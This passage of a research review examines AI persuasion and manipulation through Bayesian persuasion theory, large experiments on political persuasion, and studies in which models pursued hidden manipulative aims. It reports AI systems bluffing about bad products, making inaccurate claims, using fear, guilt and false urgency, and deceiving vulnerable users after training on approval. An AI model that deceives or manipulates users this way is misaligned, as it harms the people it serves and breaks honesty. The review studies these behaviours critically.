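Cheng and You designed the benchmark around Bayesian persuasion, but gains this large are hard to get from a Bayesian receiver. Such a receiver's beliefs must average to the prior, so the sender can gain only from jumps in the receiver's response. If the receiver reports the whole number closest to its average estimate of the right position, a receiver at 3.4 reports 3, and the sender gains by moving it to 3.5, where it reports 4. Concavifying this step function shows that no signaling scheme can gain as much as one point on any claim, yet DeepSeek-R1 gained 1.27 on average. Larger gains might be possible if the receiver picked its position by another rule, but a more likely explanation is that it doesn't account for the fact that the sender would have argued for the claim even if it were false.

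After a single message, the size of the shift depended more on which model received the message than on which model sent it. DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama-3.1-8B by 0.23 points, Qwen2.5-7B by 0.71 and Mistral-7B by 1.48, whereas the seven senders moved Llama-3.1-8B by between 0.01 and 0.23. Over three rounds, results varied more between senders than between receivers. When Cheng and You had a language model classify the arguments, the most common strategies were evidence, credibility and impact, so the arguments at least resembled attempts to inform.

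*Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tries to put the signaling scheme into words. The persuader tells the listener how honest it is, for example that it will lie about a bad car 80% of the time. The listener can then work out how much to trust a recommendation. In the adviser example, the adviser would say that it recommends the product to everyone it suits and to three in seven of the others, so the product has an even chance of suiting the user.

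Language models in the listener's role accepted 82% of offers that spelled out such calculations and 77% of offers that put the same reasoning in plain prose, compared with about 60% for ordinary persuasion. When the persuader had to estimate the listener's payoffs itself, the rates were 82% and 92%, compared with about 80% for ordinary persuasion. But nothing binds the persuader to its description of its own honesty, so the experiments by He and colleagues test cheap talk about a signaling scheme. A self-interested adviser would give whichever description got the most offers accepted.

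He and colleagues then removed parts of the messages written by one strong persuader. Its success rate with calculations was 98%. The rate fell only to 95% without the description of the scheme, but to 88% without the payoffs and the updated probability. A Bayesian listener would show the opposite pattern, because it needs the scheme but can do the arithmetic itself.

The researchers also asked 25 volunteers with AI research backgrounds to compare messages in pairs, and counted 398 votes for the two Bayesian styles against 227 for the two ordinary ones. These totals overstate the preference, because one of the five pairings compared the two Bayesian styles with each other, and every vote in it went to a Bayesian style. If every pairing produced the same number of votes, leaving that one out reduces the result to 273 to 227. The appearance of the arithmetic persuaded several volunteers, who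 said that they hadn't checked the calculations closely but that the argument looked very reasonable, like a teacher's working on a blackboard.

### Moral appeals in a buying game

GLEE is a competition in which programs bargain, negotiate and persuade against a shared pool of human and AI opponents. *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (Arnold, 2026) describes one entry. In the persuasion game, the seller sees the quality of a product each round and the buyer doesn't. Arnold's agent used Kamenica and Gentzkow's formula, which gives 3/7 in the adviser example, to decide how often to recommend a bad product. A language model then wrote the sales message. In live games, the agent bluffed too much when it followed the formula, because buyers who caught the seller bluffing even once bought less for the rest of the game. Arnold therefore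 had the agent bluff less than the formula recommends, and not at all in the first three rounds.

Arnold used a word list to sort 9,337 of the agent's messages by their main moral appeal. Buyers bought after 65.8% of the messages that appealed to loyalty and 30.9% of those that appealed to care. Much of this gap comes from what the messages recommended. The care words include "protect" and "safe", and half of the care messages honestly advised the buyer not to buy. The table shows these messages separately.

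| Main moral appeal | Share who bought, all messages | Only messages recommending the product | Only messages recommending a bad product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | 65.8% | 68.4% | 73.5% |
| Purity | 57.3% | 62.5% | 68.8% |
| Fairness | 56.1% | 63.9% | 74.1% |
| Authority | 49.2% | 52.1% | 70.5% |
| Care | 30.9% | 49.8% | 59.6% |

Loyalty and care still differ by 18.6 points among the recommendations and by 13.9 points among the bluffs. Arnold calls the results correlational because the agent chose its appeals based on what had worked before. The table shows that such choices can strongly distort the figures. Under every appeal, recommendations of bad products sold better than recommendations in general. Bad products can hardly have been more attractive, so the agent probably bluffed mainly when buyers were already buying.

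Buyers also bought more often after messages that relied on the language of evidence (62.4%) than after messages that relied on intuition (44.1%). The association was at least as strong for bluffs, where the evidence for buying can't have been sound. If the effect is causal, buyers were responding to talk of evidence rather than to evidence itself. The game records don't identify the opponents, so the analysis also can't show whether the buyers were people or programs.

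### Facts, techniques and personalization

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports by far the largest experiments on people. In them, 76,977 UK adults talked to one of 19 language models, which argued for one of 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. The newest models tested were those available in May 2025.

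The researchers randomly gave the models one of eight instructions. A basic instruction, which told the model only to be as persuasive as it could, moved people 8.34 points. An instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them 10.60 points, more than any other. Several others came from the psychology of persuasion. Two of these did worse than the basic instruction: moral reframing, which ties a position to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's experiences.

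Personalization added only 0.43 points, and no version added more than one. The models received people's initial opinions, their reasons and, in some versions, facts such as age and party. They received no measure of how a person weighs evidence, such as the λ that the adviser in the last section tried to learn. The small effect is therefore good evidence that tailoring arguments to demographic profiles adds little persuasion, but we can infer little from it about tailoring them to a person's biases.

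Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in each conversation to see why some conditions worked better. Each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation between conditions. The newer version of GPT-4o made over 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than ten otherwise.

One of the researchers' experiments suggests that the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. For some models, they generated at least a dozen candidate replies at each turn and sent the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive. This increased persuasion by 2.32 points in open models but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would account for about 0.35 points, or 15% of the gain. The 0.30 figure is an average across instructions and may not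 apply exactly here, but something else about the selected replies probably produced most of the gain.

Accuracy fell as persuasion rose. In fact-checking, 81% of all claims were rated accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, 78% of claims were rated accurate under the other instructions, compared with 62% when it was told to use facts. Selecting the most persuasive replies lowered accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that an AI using the most persuasive combination of model, instruction and training would shift people's views by 15.9 points and make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate.

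The false claims might have caused the extra persuasion or merely accompanied it. To test this, the researchers told one model to make facts up. Its persuasiveness fell by 0.73 points, which was not statistically significant. But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test was weak. Across all conditions, they found no evidence that inaccurate claims increased persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims.

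### Telling an AI to manipulate

If psychological tactics add nothing to facts, telling an AI to manipulate people should make little difference. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this using Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. In both AI conditions, the researchers gave the model a hidden goal of moving the participant in a particular direction. In one, they also told it to use specific manipulative cues. In the other, they didn't mention such cues and told it not to deceive or make up misinformation. A third group had no conversation and read cards that argued for one side.

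The topics covered three domains. In public policy, participants could sign a petition and donate part of their bonus to a campaign group. In finance, they divided a sum between a steady fund and a risky one, could ask to see an adviser, and could stake a bonus on their choice. In health, they chose between two food supplements, could ask to see an adviser, and could give up some of their bonus for a trial supply. The researchers had invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements, but participants believed the choices were real.

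A language model then searched the AI's responses for eight cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of responses when the AI was instructed to use them and in 8.8% when it was not. These figures cover only responses about public policy, where the researchers had checked that the language model's judgments were reliable.

The table shows which differences in outcomes were statistically significant. "Told" means the AI was instructed to manipulate, and "goal only" means it was not.

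| Domain | Strengthened an existing view | Switched sides | Agreed to act | Gave up money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both AIs beat the cards | Both AIs beat the cards | Both AIs beat the cards | No difference |
| Finance | Told beat goal only, which beat the cards | Both AIs beat the cards | No difference | Both AIs beat the cards |
| Health | Goal only did worse than the cards | Told beat both others | No difference | No difference |

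In public policy, the first AI used cues more than three times as often as the second but did not persuade people significantly better. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to changing the tactics while keeping the goal fixed. The comparison is imperfect because the second AI also used some cues. If each AI gave five responses and cues appeared independently in each, 84% of people in the first condition and 37% in the second would have seen at least one. Only the second AI was told not to deceive, so the two may also have differed in what they claimed as well as in their tone.

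In finance and health, by contrast, the instruction to manipulate increased some changes of belief. Nobody has reliable counts of the cues in those domains, so we can't tell from these results whether the cues caused the increases. In health, the cards may also have been unusually persuasive, because they appeared as reviews from a focus group, and participants found the AI repetitive and less knowledgeable than in the other domains.

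The researchers also looked at whether people changed their minds more in conversations that contained a particular cue. Appeals to fear and to guilt were associated with less change in beliefs and behavior, while maligning other groups and raising doubts about the person's surroundings were associated with more change in beliefs. An overall finding of no difference could therefore include some tactics that work and others that backfire. But these are correlations, and it is unclear which caused which, since an AI may turn to fear or guilt when a person is already resisting. The researchers also revised the correlations after finding a data error, and did not correct for the number of tests.

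Results also varied by country. On health and public policy, participants in India were more willing than those in the UK and US to act or give up money, although their existing views strengthened less. Detecting this pattern required measuring both beliefs and actions, since actions alone might have suggested a larger change of mind.

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison with 233 people. Participants considered hypothetical decisions about purchases or personal conflicts, each with one good option and three harmful ones, and rated the options before and after talking to one of three AIs. The first was neutral and tried to help. The second had a hidden aim to promote a harmful option, and the third had the same kind of aim plus a list of established psychological tactics.

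In the personal conflicts, people switched to a harmful option in 12.8% of cases with the neutral AI, 42.3% with the AI that had a hidden aim, and 41.5% with the AI that also had a list of tactics. For purchases, the paper's results section gives 28.3%, 61.4% and 59.6%, while its abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two. People switched much more often when the AI had a hidden aim, whichever purchase figures are used. Adding the list of tactics made almost no further difference.

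The comparison with the neutral AI mainly shows that people follow advice, because the AIs recommended different options. As the adviser example showed, even a Bayesian user will make a bad purchase if they wrongly trust the adviser who recommends it. Comparing the second and third AIs comes closer to testing technique, although the second was free to use tactics of its own. The listed tactics may also have made people more suspicious. In the purchase scenarios, 28.9% of people who faced them mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 13.2% of those who faced the second AI.

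### Measuring belief after every message

Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) tracked participants' beliefs throughout a conversation in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*. In their system, PersuasionTrace, a participant rates a claim from 0 to 100, and GPT-5 argues for whichever side the participant doesn't favor. The participant rates the claim again after each of GPT-5's messages, of which there are usually four.

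GPT-5 moved people significantly more than conversations on unrelated topics did, although, judging by the group sizes, apparently only nine people had the unrelated conversations. The paths fell into two groups: 44 people hardly moved, while 40 moved a long way early on and then drifted partly back. Measuring only before and after would have captured the second group's final position but missed the larger change along the way. The researchers say that the two groups differ mainly in how far people moved overall, so identifying finer patterns would require more data.

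Moore and colleagues also built a simulated person and tested whether it changed its mind as people do. It holds a few linked beliefs in a Bayesian network, a set of probabilities that constrain one another. For example, believing that short videos damage attention makes it more likely to believe that social media are making people stupid. A language model splits each message into claims and scores how strongly each one supports the persuader's position and how much it relies on logic, emotion or authority. The program adjusts the strength of each claim according to the simulated person's preference for each kind of appeal. It then shifts the linked beliefs a little, and a language model writes the reply.

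An AI judge scored the simulated person's conversations 81 out of 100 for human likeness, compared with 80 for real conversations and 65 for those of a plain language model playing the same part. When Moore and colleagues tried to reproduce particular people's belief changes, the three simulations they compared had nearly equal errors, from 0.143 to 0.145. The researchers treat this as a pilot result.

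The strength of each claim depends on a language model's judgment and the simulated person's rhetorical taste, not on how likely the message would be if the claim were true or false. So none of this shows that people update by Bayes' rule. Two users could read the same facts in different styles and end up with different beliefs, which the standard game rules out.

The plain language model's failures matter for benchmarks in which models play the receiver, because a high score may show only that the receiver is easy to persuade. Moore and colleagues tested a persuader that only repeated "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false", followed by the claim. The plain model moved 7.6 percentage points further for this persuader than for GPT-5, while the network-based simulation moved 6.9 points less. In one conversation about whether governments should have the right to censor the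 internet, repetition alone raised the plain model's agreement from 3% to 92%. When six persuaders competed to move the plain model, the repeating one came second, ahead of four leading language models. The researchers didn't test the repeating persuader on people, so they haven't shown that people would resist it.

### Is AI persuasion informational?

One interpretation of these experiments, which Hackenburg and colleagues favor, is that AI persuades people mainly by giving them information. Instructing models to use facts worked better than any psychological technique, and replies selected purely for their persuasiveness contained more claims. The two studies of manipulation add some support, since extra tactics usually made little difference. On this interpretation, people change their views because they hear reasons they hadn't considered, much as the standard model assumes.

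The other reading is that the number of claims is itself persuasive. A reader who can't check 20 claims may take the quantity as a sign that the speaker knows the subject or that one side has the better case. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, a commentary from a US think tank, takes this view of Hackenburg and colleagues' results and says that dense claims worked whether or not they were accurate. The experiments don't establish this, because they didn't compare equally dense sets of true and false claims, and their one attempt to increase fabrication barely changed the accuracy.

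Even if false claims persuade as well as true ones, this wouldn't settle whether AI persuasion works through cognitive bias. Someone who can't check a claim but trusts its source will update their beliefs whether or not the claim is true, and may still be weighing the evidence correctly. Conversely, a list of true claims can mislead a reader who overlooks how the AI selected them.

An AI that argues for an assigned side can usually find 20 claims for the other side too. A Bayesian who knows this would ignore the number of claims and judge only their quality. People who are swayed by the number itself make an error like the correlation neglect that Levy and colleagues studied, in which a receiver treats copies as independent evidence. A selection of facts can also act as an interpretation, because someone who already knows the arguments on both sides may learn nothing new from an AI's list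 but still change their view of which facts matter.

The experiments support, with some confidence, the narrower conclusion that when current language models argue about politics, factual claims move people more than the psychological techniques researchers have told the models to use. People may find storytelling or sympathy less convincing from a machine, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out, so the same techniques might work better for a human persuader. The experiments don't show that people give the claims the weight they deserve, which is what the standard model means by information. The volunteers who admired calculations they hadn't checked, and the buyers who responded to the language of evidence in bluffs, are slight evidence that people sometimes misjudge that weight.

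Persuasion by claims isn't automatically rational persuasion either. El-Sayed and colleagues include misrepresenting information in their definition of manipulation, so an AI that makes 22 claims, 30% of them false, could be manipulative without appealing to fear or guilt. The eight cues that Akbulut and colleagues counted include false promises but not false facts in general, so they might find no cues in such a conversation.

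Researchers could distinguish the two readings by presenting the same facts to some people as five claims and to others as twenty. Any difference in persuasion would come from the presentation. They could also tell some participants that a coin toss had decided which side the AI would argue. People who would otherwise treat the AI's choice of side as evidence should then be persuaded less.

Measuring agreement before and after a conversation can't replace such tests, because different channels can produce the same change. In the adviser example, suppose a user's belief that the product suits them rises from 30% to 50%. The table lists four ways this could happen, using the cases from earlier sections.

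| What the adviser did | Belief the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| Gave a user who updates correctly a recommendation under its best scheme | 50% |
| Gave a user with base-rate neglect a weaker recommendation | 40% |
| Used a slogan that raised the user's starting belief | 30% |
| Convinced the user that a negative review was a good sign | 12.5% |

A measurement after every message would identify the case of the slogan if the user answered before seeing any evidence. It wouldn't separate the other three cases from one another, because in all of them the change comes with the evidence. To separate those, researchers need to know the correct belief, as Tang and Ho did in their experiment with urns. Hackenburg et al. and Moore et al. asked people how much they agreed with opinions, and agreement depends on values as well as facts. Nobody can calculate the correct belief about a claim such as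 "Social media are making people stupid", so a shift of ten points could be too large, too small or exactly right.

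## Fitting a real conversation to a persuasion game

In May 2022, the economist Karthik Tadepalli asked on LessWrong, an online forum, whether Bayesian persuasion could help people learn from an AI that might be trying to persuade them. In the standard game, the sender reveals everything if its payoff is a convex (upward-curving) function of the receiver's belief, and nothing if the payoff is concave. This suggests giving an AI a convex reward.

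Suppose the adviser's reward is p², the square of the user's belief that the product suits them. Saying nothing leaves that belief at 0.3 and earns 0.3², or 0.09. Revealing whether the product suits the user earns 1 from the 30% of users it suits and 0 from the rest, an average of 0.3. No scheme earns more on average from a Bayesian user.

Charlie Steiner replied that such a game would be hard to set up, because the AI's moves might lead the person to "do something other than Bayesian updating". In the example, under the same reward, an adviser scores 1 if it convinces every user that the product suits them. If it can do this with slogans or repetition, it scores over three times as much as it would by being honest. Steiner also suspected that, for important questions, whoever designed the reward would already need to know which beliefs people ought to hold.

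In another reply, Eric Neyman said that a modeler must define every possible state in advance, which he expected to be impossible in most cases. He also noted that people choose the AI's reward, so they can penalize it for withholding information. He thought the harder problem was getting the AI to tell the truth, which the model assumes it does. The standard game builds in this assumption by committing the adviser to a scheme, so the adviser can't say "buy" more often than the scheme allows.

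To apply a persuasion game to a chat, a modeler has to specify the states, messages, priors and payoffs. They also have to decide whose objective the sender pursues and whether the sender is committed to a scheme.

### States and messages

The standard game needs a fixed list of states before the first message. A narrow question can supply one, such as Neyman's example of how much Apple's stock will rise next week, where the state could be a few relevant figures like last quarter's iPhone sales. But most chats change topic. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) describes a family planning a holiday in New York, whose conversation might move from attractions to hotels, transport and budget. A modeler could start a new game at each topic, but what the family believes about hotels will depend on what the AI said about the attractions.

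The AI also affects which states the user thinks about. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) treats a shopping assistant's choice of questions as a way to influence the customer. An assistant that asks only about screen size may keep a customer from considering battery life. The standard game can't represent this effect because it assumes the receiver knows all the states from the start.

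A chat log records every message exactly. Whoever runs the language model can also calculate how likely it was to write a given reply, because the model produces text by assigning a probability to each possible next word or part of a word. They could calculate the reply's probability under a prompt that says the product suits the user and under one that says it doesn't, then divide the first by the second to get the likelihood ratio.

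A user has almost certainly never seen a particular 200-word reply before, so they have to sort it into a category, such as "a warm recommendation". *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) notes that the sender in the standard game needs no more signals than the receiver has actions. A modeler might therefore sort every reply into "buy" or "don't buy", but this assumes, before looking at any data, that wording makes no difference.

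Users also write messages, which change what the AI says next. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) contrasts this with an educational game about fake news in which a fixed decision tree limits the possible responses. For a chat, researchers typically write a prompt of about a paragraph, and the model's training determines the rest. Two users in the same experimental condition can therefore read quite different arguments, partly because of what they wrote.

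### Priors and payoffs

In the standard game, both sides have the same prior about the state. In a chat, a researcher can ask the user for their prior. It is harder to find out what the user believes about the AI, and those beliefs determine how much weight the user gives its messages.

Wardle and colleagues studied transcripts from DebunkBot, a chatbot that other researchers built to argue people out of conspiracy theories. Some participants resisted because they found the chatbot naive. One told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows". Someone who imagines that a chatbot draws on all available knowledge may accept the same reply as expert opinion. In the game, these people assign different likelihood ratios to the same message. Wardle and colleagues warn that researchers rarely measure such views before an experiment, and so may attribute an effect to the argument when it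 came from what people already thought of the speaker.

A chat reveals even less about payoffs, since a purchase shows what the user chose but not what they gained. *Selective Elicitation* cites two experiments by Salvi and colleagues, with 2,012 participants, in which a chatbot promoted randomly chosen e-books. People selected the promoted books substantially more often than when the books were placed prominently in search results. Yet when participants could trade their book for a dollar, the researchers found no significant drop in how much people persuaded by the chatbot valued their books. These people may have liked the books, or the chatbot may still have been influencing them when they made the second choice.

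### Whose objective?

An adviser in a shop's app has at least two parties behind it: the company that developed the language model and the shop that operates the app. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that OpenAI's models take instructions from OpenAI, developers who build on the models, and users. OpenAI gives each instruction a level of authority and tells the model to follow the higher one when instructions conflict. OpenAI also says it intends to optimize responses for the user's benefit, not revenue. According to *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI and Microsoft say that sponsored content should not influence a chatbot's ordinary answers.

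These statements describe what the companies want, but training can produce something else. In Williams and Carroll's experiments, models trained on approval learned to deceive vulnerable users. A model's behavior also depends on the user, and no single sales objective describes a model that favors sponsors for one user and not for another. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reproduced an earlier finding that language models favor sponsored products when recommending purchases. A user request of about thirty tokens removed this effect in all twelve models tested, although the paper treats harmful sponsored products as an exception.

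A trained model may not be pursuing the outcome. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that an AI can learn manipulative behavior by imitating human writing that contains it, even if nobody intends it to.

A modeler can avoid specifying the AI's objective by measuring how often the AI recommends suitable and unsuitable products, then treating those rates as the signaling scheme. Whatever the objective, the user's response depends on the scheme and on their beliefs about it. The objective does matter for predicting how the scheme would change in new circumstances, such as after a change in the law.

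### Is a trained model committed?

*Information Bargaining* (2025) divides commitment into two steps. The sender chooses a signaling scheme, then commits to it in front of the receiver. A released language model satisfies the first step because its weights, the numbers set during training, determine the probability of every reply to every prompt. Those probabilities stay the same until somebody changes the model or its instructions, so the model can't make an exception as a human salesperson can.

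The second step is missing, because users don't know those probabilities. The developer may not know them either without running tests. A fixed rule doesn't make the adviser's recommendations credible if the user can't see it. If the developer keeps training the model on sales, the rule will also drift toward recommending the product to everyone as long as users keep buying.

Users could learn the rule from experience. In *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion*, Probine, Karabag and Topcu (2025) study a receiver who doesn't know the scheme but learns the true state after every round and counts how often each signal came with each state. They prove an upper limit on how much worse the sender does than in the standard game. The limit is low when the receiver has seen many rounds, the scheme uses few signals and each signal leaves the receiver far from indifferent. The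 adviser's best scheme in the standard game doesn't meet the last condition, because a user who hears "buy" is exactly indifferent.

Suppose a user has heard "buy" ten times before, knows how each product turned out, and follows the next recommendation if at least five of the ten were suitable. The adviser always recommends suitable products and chooses how many unsuitable ones to recommend as well.

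| Chance that a recommended product suits the user | Share of users told "buy" | Chance that a user follows | Share who buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 62% | 37% |
| 60% | 50% | 83% | 42% |
| 70% | 43% | 95% | 41% |
| 100% | 30% | 100% | 30% |

When half of the recommendations are good, many users will by chance have seen more bad ones than good ones, and will ignore the next. The adviser therefore sells more by being somewhat more honest than the standard game requires. Probine and colleagues likewise find that when the receiver has to infer the sender's scheme, the sender often does better with signals that make the right action clearer.

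Chats rarely give a user enough comparable rounds to learn the model's policy, and the company may replace the model before the user has learned it. A trained policy therefore counts as full commitment only for users who know how it behaves. For other users, the modeler has to add the user's belief about the policy, which may be wrong.

### Three users who make the same choices

Even a modeler who has settled all these questions may be unable to tell from purchases which model is right. The following comparison is an original derivation from the formulas in earlier sections, not a published result. It concerns three users who all consider a product that suits 30% of people:

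- The *neglectful* user gives the prior too little weight, with a = 0.5 and b = 1 in Grether's rule.
- The *framed* user has read a slogan that raised their starting belief to 0.396, and updates correctly from there.
- The *keen* user has correct beliefs but has come to want the product more, so they buy when the chance that it suits them is at least 0.396 instead of 0.5.

As before, the neglectful user treats the prior odds as 0.655 and needs a likelihood ratio of 1.53 to reach even odds. The framed user starts from odds of 0.655 and needs the same ratio. The keen user needs the correct odds to reach 0.655, and 3/7 × 1.53 is 0.655. (The figure 0.396 is both a starting belief and a threshold only because a is one half.)

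All three groups therefore buy exactly when the message has a likelihood ratio of at least 1.53. They buy equally often under any scheme in which the adviser sends one message about this product. Under the adviser's best scheme, 76% of each group buy.

If a suitable product is worth 1 to the neglectful and framed users and an unsuitable one is worth −1, they lose 0.16 on average. The keen user's lower threshold would make sense if a suitable product were worth 1.53 to them, and at that value they break even. The same sales record is therefore evidence of harm under the neglectful and framed models, and of no harm under the keen model.

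### Telling the three apart

An empty message, such as "Let me look into that for you", changes only the neglectful user's belief. On its own, it may not change sales, because under the old scheme everyone who hears "buy" already buys and everyone else knows the product is unsuitable. To change sales, the adviser has to combine the empty message with a weaker recommendation.

Suppose it says "buy" to all suited users and to five in seven of the others, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.4. Nobody buys without the empty message. Adding that message raises the belief of neglectful users who hear "buy" to 53%, so they buy. They make up 80% of the neglectful group, and nobody in the other two groups buys.

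Asking people what they believe separates all three without an extra message.

| User | Belief before the recommendation | Belief when buying | Buys after an empty message and a weak "buy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglectful | 0.3 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Framed | 0.396 | 0.5 | No |
| Keen | 0.3 | 0.396 | No |

A product with a different base rate also helps tell the types of user apart. If the product suits 20% of people, the adviser's best scheme sells to 60% of neglectful users and 51% of keen ones. Sales to framed users depend on how the slogan works. If the slogan sets their belief at 0.396 whatever the product, 72% buy. If it multiplies their odds by 1.53, as before, 51% buy, so purchases again don't distinguish them from keen users.

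This last ambiguity is an instance of a known problem. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) explains that whatever belief we attribute to a person, some set of payoffs would explain their choices. In *Measuring Expectations*, Manski (2004) recommends that economists measure people's subjective probabilities directly instead of inferring them from choices.

However, people may misreport what they believe, or form an opinion only because somebody asked. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) proposes inferring beliefs using a second uncertain fact, in which the person must have no stake once the state is known. In the adviser example, this fact might be the result of a laboratory test on the product. What the person expects the result to be in each state then indirectly reveals how likely they think each state is.

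A failed empty-message test wouldn't rule out base-rate neglect, because a neglectful user who keeps track of the evidence and applies the bias only once, at the end, would respond like a framed user. A successful test could also come from the resets mentioned earlier, since a user who reset their belief to 0.5 before hearing the weak recommendation would buy, whichever of the three types they resembled.

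In *Fooling Yourself*, Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026) asked people to work out which of two suspects had committed a series of thefts. The form of an empty message strongly affected how people responded to it. When the message was a detail of the investigation that named neither suspect, people changed their reported belief 76% of the time, and the average change across all such messages was 0.142. When people were told openly that there was no new information, they still changed their reported belief 62% of the time, but the average change was only 0.051, and resets to 0.5 almost disappeared.

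"Let me look into that for you" is closer to openly stating that there is no new information, so it might hardly affect real users. An anecdote about the factory might affect them more. To distinguish base-rate neglect from a reset, the researcher would have to ask for the user's belief right after the empty message and check whether it was nearer to 0.396 or 0.5.

### A bias or a false belief about the adviser?

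A Bayesian user with wrong beliefs about the adviser could make the same purchases. Under its best scheme for a neglectful user, the adviser says "buy" to 65% of the people the product doesn't suit. A Bayesian who believes the share is only 3/7, or 43%, also reaches even odds after hearing "buy" and buys. This user updates correctly but uses the wrong likelihoods, which economists call a *misspecified model*.

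Bohren and Hauser (2024), in *Behavioral Foundations of Model Misspecification*, prove when a biased updating rule can be translated into a misspecified model. With two states, the prior must lie strictly between the lowest and highest beliefs that the biased user can reach. This follows from Bayes plausibility, since a Bayesian can't expect every message to move their belief in the same direction. The neglectful user ends up at 0 or 0.5, with the prior of 0.3 in between, so the translation works. (The theorem itself excludes messages that prove a state, as "don't buy" does here, but direct calculation gives the same result.)

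The translation fails for an empty message sent on its own. The message always moves the neglectful user's belief from 0.3 to 0.396, and no Bayesian who starts at 0.3 could expect that change. Bohren and Hauser note that this problem disappears if the distorted prior is the one the person really holds, as it is for the framed user.

The imagined Bayesian expects to hear "buy" 60% of the time but hears it 76% of the time, so they might eventually notice something is wrong. With more than two possible beliefs, several misspecified models can fit the same updating rule. Bohren and Hauser show that a researcher can choose between them by also finding out, before the message arrives, what the person expects to believe after hearing it. Those expectations affect decisions such as whether to consult the adviser.

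Telling both users the adviser's true rule would distinguish them. The mistaken Bayesian would see that "buy" justifies a belief of only 0.396 and stop buying, while the neglectful user, who already knew the rule, would keep buying.

### Inferring what someone wants from what they do

All these tests assume that the modeler has a short list of candidates. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows why the list is needed. It describes a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into behavior and contains all the person's biases. Even an observer who knows exactly what the person would do in every situation can't work out either part, because any reward function fits any behavior if the planner is strange enough.

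Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behavior fails, because some absurd explanations are among the simplest available. One is that the person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do. Another is that they want nothing and act from habit. A third is that they are perfectly *anti*-rational and always do what they want least. Each of these adds very little to a description of the behavior itself. A realistic account takes much more information, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates.

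An AI that acts on the wrong explanation can do great damage. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and infers from their purchases that they like the products. In the adviser example, a system that learned payoffs from sales to users influenced by framing could infer that they wanted the product and so recommend it to them even more often.

Their remedy is to add *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behavior, which observation alone can't supply. The belief tests above rely on one such assumption, that people report their beliefs sincerely. This has to be assumed because a report is itself behavior, and a sufficiently odd planner could produce any report.

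Even calling a rule a bias requires such an assumption. *Variational Bayes and non-Bayesian Updating* (2024) notes that, to protect against a wrong model, some statisticians recommend giving evidence less than full weight, which Grether's rule does when a = 1 and b is below 1. A user who discounts a chatbot's advice this way may be making a mistake, or may be sensibly cautious about a scheme they can't see.

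Looking at how a person reaches a decision can help reveal their goals. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is better. She makes the same move in both cases, though her goals are opposite. An observer could tell which goal she had if they could see whether she based her estimate on the cards or on Bob's manner, and understood what each step in her thinking meant.

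### What manipulation includes that the game leaves out

A modeler who has correctly identified everyone's payoffs and beliefs may still be unable to say whether the adviser manipulated anyone. Carroll and colleagues find that definitions of manipulation draw on incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

An AI has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. The sender's payoff in a persuasion game represents this incentive fairly well. It doesn't account for behavior the AI learned by imitating its training data, because that behavior doesn't come from the reward.

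Intent is harder to represent. Carroll and colleagues say that a system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behavior affects some objective. Two advisers could both recommend the product to 65% of unsuited users, one because it learned to copy transcripts of salespeople and the other because it worked out what sells. They would have the same signaling scheme, and users would respond to them identically. A researcher could try to tell them apart by changing how users react, for instance by having all users ignore recommendations that come with a slogan. The planner should then drop the slogan, while the imitator should keep using it. Carroll and colleagues discuss a test of this sort, but say that researchers haven't agreed on how to measure intent.

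Influence is covert to the extent that the person is unaware of how the AI is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues argue that someone who knows about the influence and meaningfully agrees to it is being persuaded rather than manipulated. A student might ask an AI to talk them into studying more mathematics. The same pep talk could change an unsuspecting student's payoffs in the same way, so the game would look identical in both cases. Influence can also be covert when the user knows the signaling scheme, because they can know how often the adviser recommends unsuitable products without knowing that it tested forty slogans on people like them.

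Asking people is an unreliable way to measure covertness. They may be wrong about how a system works, and asking whether the AI influenced them may prompt them to say yes.

The game includes the user's gains and losses, but no baseline to compare them with. In the standard game, users do no worse under the adviser's best scheme than with no adviser, but 0.3 worse than with full disclosure. Carroll and colleagues describe attempts to use people's "natural shifts" as the baseline, meaning how they would have changed without the system. They point out that choosing this baseline requires a value judgment, since it isn't obvious what a person's life without recommendation systems would look like, or that it would be better.

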